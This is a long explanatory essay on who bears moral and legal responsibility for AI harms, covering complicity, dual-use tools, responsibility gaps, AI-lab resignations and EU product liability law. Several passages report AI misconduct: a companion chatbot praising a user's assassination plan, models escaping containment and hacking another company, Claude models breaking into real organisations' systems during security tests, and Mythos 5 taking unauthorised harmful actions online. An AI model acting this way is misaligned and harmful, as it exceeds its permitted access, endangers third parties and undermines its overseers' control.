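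A choice has to be informed to have this effect. If the shopkeeper had filled lemonade bottles with weedkiller, a customer who served some to a guest would not have chosen to poison anyone, and responsibility would trace back to the shopkeeper. AI agents make it easier to use people who don't know what they are helping to do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. A burglar could have an agent hire one person to collect a key and another to carry a box. Neither would need to know about the burglary, so their choices would not relieve the burglar of responsibility.

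Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The thief's choice was free and informed, but the court still held the decorator liable because he should have guarded against such a theft. So even when one person freely commits a theft, someone else may also be responsible for making it possible.

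Suppose a second customer tells the shopkeeper that he will use the knife to kill his brother tonight. The knife is the same and this customer's choice is just as free, but a shopkeeper who sells it to him is clearly to blame. The condition about intervening choice is therefore false as a general rule.

English law reaches a similar result. According to Krook, an accessory is someone who intentionally assists or encourages a crime. Even slight encouragement is enough, and the Court of Appeal accepted that a man who is told of a plan to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has encouraged the murder. In a 1958 case, the judge Patrick Devlin said that a person who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be an accessory even if he is indifferent to the killing and cares only about the profit.

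Philosophers disagree about what makes such a seller complicit. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally do their share of it, even if that share makes no difference. He gives the example of the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, when so many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. His account explains why a seller who joins the plot is guilty. It works less well for a seller who only wants to be paid for a knife, and Kutz treats merely making a wrong easier as a harder case.

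Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Their blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how much they contributed. Wanting the wrong to happen adds to the blame. This account suits makers better, because an AI company rarely wants its users to commit crimes but may know a good deal about the help it gives them.

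Whether a company knows about a customer's plan is less clear when the customer has told only its software. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and that his purpose was to kill the Queen. Krook reports that the chatbot answered "I'm impressed" and "That's very wise". Police later arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability.

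The company may have known nothing about Chail's plan, since no employee needs to have read the conversation. But it had put a program in a shopkeeper's position, and the program responded as no decent shopkeeper would. A company that makes software for intimate conversations can foresee that some users will confess violent plans, even if it has never heard of Chail. Chail was also mentally ill, which makes it harder to argue that his free choice relieved the company of responsibility for what he did.

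### Tools with one main use and tools with thousands

Suppose a company sells an app that hides on another person's phone and forwards their messages, and 900 of its 1,000 customers use it to spy on a partner. The product makes the next customer's plan fairly obvious even if the customer never states it, so the company knows almost as much about that customer as the shopkeeper knew about the man who wanted to kill his brother.

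Many tools are harder to judge because they are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Security experts use hacking software to break into a client's computers, with permission, and find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals can use the same software. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, apply the principle "first, do no harm" to such tools. If a tool makes attacks much easier but helps defenders much less, its makers should not release it to the public.

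This is a better test than counting good and bad users. A tool that 99% of its owners use well could still be indefensible if the other 1% could use it to shut down a hospital. The test also accounts for what people could already do. A program that repeats a well-known attack gives criminals little help, even if many of them download it.

The builder of a general-purpose model knows much less about what its customers want than the builder of a program made for one task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst et al., 2026) explains that the developers of a program that screens job applicants know its task and can test how well the program does it. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and check code. Other companies can train it further without telling the original builder why, and the usual tests of its abilities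 often don't resemble the work people give it.

This weakens the case for blaming the builder for any one use, but the builder may still foresee some kinds of misuse. Happe and colleagues point out that the skill older hacking tools required limited who could use them, whereas AI agents let far more people attempt an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and it limited public access. A company that does this has foreseen a kind of misuse, though it can't say who would commit it.

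### Knowing how many but not who

A builder can also foresee roughly how often misuse will happen. Suppose one customer in a million buys a knife to hurt someone. A shop that sells 1,000 knives a year will serve such a customer about once in a thousand years, so the owner can reasonably ignore the possibility. OpenAI said at its developer event in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million misused its products in a given week, that would be 1,200 people.

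At that scale, the total is much easier to predict than any one person's behaviour. If the users act independently, the total will fall between about 1,130 and 1,270 in 19 weeks out of 20. The company can be almost certain that serious misuse will happen next week without having any reason to suspect a particular user.

These two kinds of foresight give a maker different duties. A maker who foresees a particular crime should refuse to help that customer. If the maker foresees only a rate of misuse, there is no particular customer to refuse, but the maker can change the product, the instructions or the terms of sale. A maker who says "we couldn't have known what he would do" has answered a charge about one user but has not defended the design.

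How much the maker should change depends partly on the benefits. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 do serious harm that they could not have done without the model. A filter would stop 54 of them, but would also wrongly refuse one in every 10,000 users, which is 120,000 people a week. If each of them loses two minutes, they lose 4,000 hours in total, or about 74 hours for each harm prevented. That is a small loss if the harm is the theft of someone's life savings. The loss would be much greater if some of the refused users were nurses with an urgent question about a dose.

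Suppose the company could stop the remaining six only by withdrawing the model. It could reasonably argue that the benefits to more than a billion people justify keeping the model in use. But those benefits don't justify leaving out the filter, because people could have nearly all of them with the filter in place.

The benefits also go mostly to users, while the victims of fraud may never have used the model. A large total benefit can show that a product is worth having, but it doesn't compensate those victims or show that the company treated them fairly.

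Heather Douglas's *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) distinguishes recklessness from negligence, and makers can be guilty of either. People are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk with others, and negligent if they don't notice such a risk but should have. Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid both, and judges what they should have noticed by what others in their field could foresee. A company that knew about the 54 harms and left out the filter to save money would be reckless, and one that never looked into misuse would be negligent if its competitors were all studying it.

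Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a related objection to describing foreseeable malfunctions as a cause of "unintended harms". The harms are usually unintended, but that doesn't relieve the makers of responsibility for them, just as a drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone without meaning to.

The maker's defence is therefore partly right. The company did not commit the 60 crimes, and nobody should treat it as if it had planned them. But it is responsible for exposing people to the avoidable part of the risk, even if nobody can tell which 54 victims the filter would have saved. The company's responsibility does not make the criminals less guilty.

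### How far back responsibility goes

An AI system has many makers besides the company that sells it. If a fraudster uses a model to empty a pension account, those who contributed may include the model's developer, the firm that built an app on it, the workers who rated its answers and the engineers who designed the chips. Happe and colleagues find that users, toolmakers and the companies that supply the underlying models similarly share responsibility for AI hacking agents.

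Luciano Floridi proposed in 2016 that everyone in a network that produces a harm should be responsible for all of it by default, and that individuals could then show why they should not be. The proposal resembles the way a neural network is trained. When the network gives a wrong answer, training sends a correction back through all its layers.

One objection to Floridi's approach is that it blames too many people. A worker who spent a month rating recipes would begin with full responsibility for the stolen pension. Floridi answers that he is describing responsibility without fault, which is meant to give everyone a reason to make the network safer. But the worker can't do much to make it safer, and neither can the company that supplies the electricity, since it can't tell a fraud from a homework question. The approach is most useful for people who could both learn about the harm and do something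 about it, so it still matters whether someone could foresee and prevent the harm.

Some people whose work is far removed from any misuse hold themselves responsible. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. O'Callahan could not have prevented a particular fraud, but he could see what his work was for and stop doing it.

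### "Someone else would build it"

A maker who accepts all this can still say that refusing would change nothing. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone else, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

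If only the results matter, George should apparently take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought that people are especially responsible for what they themselves do, and that George's convictions are not just one more item to weigh against the salary.

Even someone who disagrees with Williams has to check the colleague's prediction. Suppose George would do 70% as much weapons research as his eager replacement. Let p be the chance that the post stays empty if he refuses. Counting the replacement's output as 1, the expected amount of research is 0.7 if George accepts and 1 − p if he refuses. Accepting reduces the research only if

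0.7 < 1 − p,

so p has to be below 30%. If George is unusually talented and the laboratory would struggle to replace him, he slows the research more by staying away.

The colleague's argument can justify taking the job if George really would make things better by accepting, but it is a poor excuse. Suppose ten chemists are willing to do the job, and each says that one of the others would have taken it. All ten are right, but the one who takes it still does the research. Kutz's account explains why the excuse is poor, since it holds that people can be responsible for taking part in a wrong even when their participation makes no difference.

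NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* describes AI companies as also reasoning that someone else will get there anyway, so it is better for the responsible company to get there first. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every company had such a rule, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

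Acting on the argument can also create the competitors its proponents warn about. Alberto Romero, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes xAI as an attempt to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic as an attempt to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI as an attempt to stop DeepMind. His account oversimplifies the companies' histories, but each new company did give the others another rival to cite.

### The argument over leaving in autumn 2026

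In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". People at Anthropic understand the danger, he wrote, but continue because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). Other researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low.

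Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, because competition pushes every company to underinvest in safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, notes that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction, so the case for leaving doesn't depend on believing extinction is likely.

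On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, published an open letter in Transformer (2026) urging people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, including better information and resources than outsiders have. But he thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the claims that the United States must build advanced AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals, because none of them is ready to do so safely. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, and he writes that it needs people like his readers. His interest in recruiting them is a reason to check his argument carefully, though it also means that he can offer them other work.

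The blogger Scott Alexander took the other side in a post against what he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as preferring first a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and second a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he wants to keep open a third plan, in which those companies stay ahead, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them only when a less careful rival is about to catch up.

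Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Scott Alexander's plan amounts to a much cruder one, in which America races ahead because Americans are the good guys. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's plan supplies a reason, but it requires a company to judge correctly that it is more careful than its rivals, that its lead is long enough to be useful, and that it will slow down when the time comes. Competition gives every company a motive to believe it is more careful than its rivals and to put off slowing down.

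Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company could pause its research on more capable models on its own, move the staff to safety and existing products, and resume if nobody else paused. This would test the claim that someone else would build such models anyway, though the company would lose some time.

For an individual, the replaceability argument depends on the job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a safety-minded engineer refuses a job making AI systems safer, an equally good engineer who doesn't care about extinction risk will take it. A commenter concluded the opposite, that an equally good replacement would free the first engineer to do something else. Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be just as talented but would choose research that helps release the next model. He admits that similar reasoning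 might also justify working on more powerful models, which he thinks would be a mistake, and that he has no clear-cut answer.

Alexander's own later post on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, makes the premise harder to accept for the best researchers, describing them as "nearly irreplaceable". If so, a researcher like Coxon can't easily say that leaving makes no difference. But being hard to replace also gives those who stay more power, and Alexander wants them to organise so that they could strike together or refuse to build a dangerous design. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, supports both objecting from inside and resigning in public, since companies fear losing the talent they need.

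Coxon's resignation is some evidence that leaving can have an effect. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed him. But the resignation wasn't the only cause, because staff had been pressing for more caution since July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked another AI company. A month later, Bengio still described the pace as relentless.

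Lepora and Goodin discuss an older version of this choice. In 1994, aid agencies were feeding and treating Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by people who had organised the genocide. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left rather than strengthen the organisers, while other aid workers stayed because the refugees needed help. Lepora and Goodin think that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be justified in staying, if enough good comes of it.

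On that view, a researcher who shares Coxon's fears but makes models more powerful has a weaker case for staying, because the work itself adds to the danger. A safety researcher has a better case if the work changes what the company does rather than only making the next model easier to sell. Either could keep finding reasons to stay, whatever the company did. Halberstadt therefore advises people to state publicly, before they join, what would make them resign, so that their friends can hold them to it.

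## Who answers when a learning machine does harm nobody chose

The fraudster, the burglar and the man with the kitchen knife in the earlier examples all chose to do harm, so at least one person was clearly to blame. A machine that learns can hurt someone even though no user, deployer or developer wanted it to. Some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anybody in certain cases of this kind, which they call responsibility gaps.

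### Matthias and the lift

The term dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so its maker can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
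3. Its operator can't do so either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does in that situation.

People usually assign blame for ordinary machines according to who had control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the buyer didn't agree to handle explosions. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning.

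Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable and don't show that anyone built it badly. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child.

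Matthias admits that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly. He dismisses this knowledge as useless for assigning responsibility, because a statistic doesn't guarantee against a particular error. But a manufacturer can be responsible for a foreseeable rate of harm, like the earlier company with 1,200 misusers a week. Suppose the lifts leave someone waiting for more than 20 minutes once in every 100,000 trips. In a tower with 5,000 trips a day, this happens about every 20 days. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes, and it bears some responsibility if it leaves the rule out.

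A maker may still test a machine well, limit it sensibly and warn its customers, and the machine may then do something no expert would have expected. But such cases are much rarer than Matthias suggests.

### Sparrow and the bomber

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. If a person did this, it would be a war crime.

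Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect that an army owes its enemies, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He then rules out each of the candidates:

- *The programmers.* They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The more it decides for itself, the less they can predict or control it, just as parents don't control their grown-up children.
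- *The commanding officer.* An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, blaming the officer means punishing someone for a decision they didn't control.
- *The machine.* Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and so to make it suffer in a way that people could pity. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

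Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines and must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use weapons that create one.

His case depends heavily on what it means for a machine to choose its own targets. He accepts that the comparison with artillery may work if the weapon is merely unpredictable. He calls the further sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target "somewhat mysterious". An officer who sends a weapon without that further freedom remains responsible.

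Sparrow also compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them fully. This comparison may work against him, because a commander can be guilty of sending out fighters whom nobody can properly hold to account. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children under fifteen and using them to fight. The court didn't have to show that he controlled each child's decisions, though it didn't convict him for each death they caused.

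### Accepting the risk in advance

The artillery example suggests that anyone who releases an unpredictable machine accepts responsibility for the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller add that when a risk is reasonable, it may be acceptable that nobody is to blame for the harm. Bridges sometimes collapse even though their engineers took every sensible precaution. Simpson and Müller think people can tolerate similar accidents with AI if its makers reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person low, and make failures as rare as the technology allows.

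*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects that this assumes an answer to the main question, what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have had centuries to work this out for bridges. The objection is a good one for new kinds of system, though some precautions, such as checking whether a test machine has an internet connection, don't need a new theory.

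Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. For example, a general could publicly agree, as a condition of high office, to answer for whatever an army's autonomous weapons do. This would give victims' relatives someone to question and the general a strong reason to be careful. But an agreement can't make a person guilty. If a father agrees to go to prison for any burglary his son commits, he still isn't guilty of the burglary. People can, however, accept a duty in advance to explain, compensate and, if necessary, resign.

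### Four gaps

Explaining, compensating and deserving blame are different things, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has run several of them together. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* exists if nobody deserves blame, as when a self-driving car crashes in a way that none of the people involved could have predicted or prevented.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists if people can't explain their decisions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient why a program produced a diagnosis.
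- A *public accountability gap* exists if citizens can't get an explanation from officials, for example because a private contractor wrote the software and keeps it secret.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists if the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't carry it out. A manager may sincerely believe that her customers' privacy isn't her concern.

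These gaps can also arise without machine learning, for example in a large bureaucracy that uses simple software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and suits people's abilities. They call this "meaningful human control".

Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate also repeats older disputes about responsibility, including how much weight to give attitudes such as resentment. Someone who thinks being responsible means deserving resentment will find more responsibility gaps than someone who thinks it means owing an explanation.

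In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody. For example, a hospital may have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and handing the choice to a machine could spare the doctor that burden. But the hospital would still have to choose the machine's rule, and the family of the patient who died could reasonably ask why the hospital had preferred, for instance, younger patients to those who arrived first. The case for welcoming a gap is therefore stronger for the doctor than for the managers who approve the rule.

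### Many hands and the nearest pair

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little. Political theorists identified it long before anyone worried about learning machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility gets harder as a system gets more complex.

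Suppose a hospital program recommends drug doses. An engineer knows that it assumes an average adult weight, a nurse knows that the new ward treats frail patients, and a manager has the power to turn it off. Together they have what they need to prevent an overdose, but none of them has all of it. Better communication can solve this problem of many hands, and a manager who failed to arrange it may be to blame. It can't close Matthias's gap, in which they couldn't have predicted the overdose even if they had shared everything they knew.

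Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), using cases such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, which automation had given them little practice in doing. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

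When a learning machine does harm nobody chose, the operator may deserve some of the blame, though a few case studies can't show how often such harm occurs. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

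### Dutch parents and Australian debts

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a learning program to decide which applications needed checking. The program learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, and it treated not being Dutch as a sign of higher risk. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked high-scoring applications got no information about why the scores were high.

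An official in that position could easily become a moral crumple zone and take the blame, because a human being appeared to have made the decision. But most of the damage also depended on the authority's reading of the law, under which a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean repaying a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019.

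A parliamentary committee criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the courts in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), and the government resigned the following month. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. This was mainly a problem of many hands. People could have seen that nationality was a bad measure of honesty, and that the repayments were far too harsh, without predicting what the program would learn.

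Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, did not use machine learning. It took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with their benefit claims. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to owe money. People in her position had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

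A court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about its legality before it began. Frontline staff had also told managers that the debts were wrong. In 2024, the public service's own investigation found that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct.

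Robodebt's formula was simple enough for a schoolchild to check, and nobody lost control of it. People with the authority and information to stop it didn't. The case supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that gaps in accountability can arise without a learning machine, and it gives us reason to be suspicious when an organisation blames its software.

### The security tests of 2026

The best recent test of Matthias's argument involves systems that behaved in ways their developers hadn't predicted. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models entered the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier.

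Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. In July it concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, which seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise.

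By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. It concluded that the models had been biased in how they interpreted evidence that the systems were real, and reckless in pursuing their task. It also said it should have relied less on the models' statements about what they believed. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued goals of their own.

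Anthropic's tests before release hadn't led it to expect misconduct this serious, and it could find no single cause in the models' training. So perhaps nobody made a decision that led to the recklessness. But Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The partner should have isolated them and Anthropic should have checked, whatever the models were likely to do. On these facts, there was no responsibility gap for exposing other organisations to the risk.

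Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which nobody could blame a faulty connection, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took unauthorised actions online. It is also getting harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen such conduct. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company warns that these figures may not predict real-world behaviour. Even so, a developer who now ran a similar test without checking the connection would be reckless.

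Someone else needs to check Anthropic's judgement of its own conduct. The company has agreed to give METR, the independent evaluator, access to the records and employees.

### Paying without blaming

The owner of a hacked computer or the parent of an injured child may need money well before anyone settles who was to blame. Strict liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm even if nobody proves the defendant was at fault. Suppose a company sells a million robot dogs a year, and ten of them injure a child in ways no careful engineer would have foreseen. Each injury costs €200,000. If the families have to prove carelessness, they will get nothing. Under strict liability the company pays €2 million, which it can recover by adding €2 to the price of each dog. It also has a reason to spend up to €1.6 million on a change that would prevent eight of the injuries.

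Manufacturers in Europe have had a version of this duty since the 1980s. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends it to software. The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information doesn't count as a product, so the directive doesn't let anyone sue over a mistake in an e-book. Courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose counts as a software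 defect or as incorrect information.

The rule on learning is almost a direct reply to Matthias. The European Union explains in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The maker of the galloping dog can't escape liability by showing that the dog learned to gallop after the sale, if the company still controlled the dog's software. A company that can still send updates generally has that control, and may also be liable for failing to send one needed for safety.

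Manufacturers do have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This could bring back a version of the responsibility gap, because the dog's maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the gallop in advance. The family could answer that the defect was the lack of a speed limit near children, which any engineer could have discovered. Countries can remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland has long done without it.

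Someone hurt by a complicated program may have no idea how it works, so the directive makes it easier to prove a case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
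- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Some rules also cover harm that several parties helped cause. If a faulty model makes an app dangerous, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's developer, and the two companies can usually argue later about how to divide it. A hacker's choice to exploit a defect doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. Companies can't opt out of these rules in their terms of service.

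Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover damage to property or data used only for work, or financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. The family of the child hurt by the dog could therefore claim, but the executive on the 34th floor and the companies that Claude models hacked could not. The wrongful debts in a case like the Dutch one would not be enough for a claim either. Free open-source software is also exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, though a company that builds it into a product can be liable for its defects.

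### Modified systems and missing laws

Companies often change an AI system after buying it. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Similarly, the EU's AI Act (2024) gives the legal duties of a provider to anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system, such as a program that screens job applicants, or substantially modifies one. The same applies to anyone who gives another system, including a general-purpose model, a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by turning a chatbot into a recruiting tool.

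In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people prove that somebody's fault had led an AI system to harm them, and it could have covered discrimination and financial loss. The Commission dropped the plan in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The legal publisher Chambers notes that much of AI liability therefore still depends on national law.

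National governments have to write the Product Liability Directive into their own laws by 9 December. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia, and predicted that many others would be late. Until a country does this, an injured person there generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company.

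The United Kingdom may take a similar approach. The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out its October 2026 proposals to treat AI systems and the design features of social media and other online platforms as products. The commission would also let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. It is taking comments until 14 January 2027 and expects to make its recommendations in late 2027. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce instead thinks judges can adapt existing English law to AI case by case.

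### What compensation leaves out

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules alone can close a responsibility gap. If the robot dog's maker pays the family €200,000, the payment doesn't show whether anyone was careless or oblige anyone to apologise. It also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to answer for the decision to kill.

A payment can make people feel less responsible. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. At those centres, lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw extra time as something they could buy. A company that treats injuries as a cost of €2 per dog may likewise see them as something it can pay for. That is a reason to keep asking who could have prevented the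 injuries, though not a good reason to deny the families their money.

Robodebt's victims received money before a full explanation. The Australian government settled their class action in 2020 without admitting liability. In 2023, a royal commission reported who had known what. Lawyers used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

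## How far makers can control use and its effects

Compensation comes after an injury. Preventing an injury requires control, which is the ability to bring about a chosen result and restore it when something disturbs it. The owner of a thermostat can control a room's temperature without being able to predict the weather, because the thermostat detects when the room gets colder and turns up the heating. Being able to predict a cold spell does not by itself give a forecaster the means to do anything about it.

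Control is also more than influence. An advertiser influences how many people buy a car but can't set the number. People can be responsible for things they don't control, as when a dog's owner has to pay for a bite that happened while a neighbour was walking the dog. A maker who can't control a machine may still be responsible for releasing it.

### Who or what the machine responds to

A person can have a finger on the button and still lack the kind of control that matters morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention someone whose whole task is to push a button when a light comes on. That person causes the result but has no information with which to judge it. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, adapting a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza:

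- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

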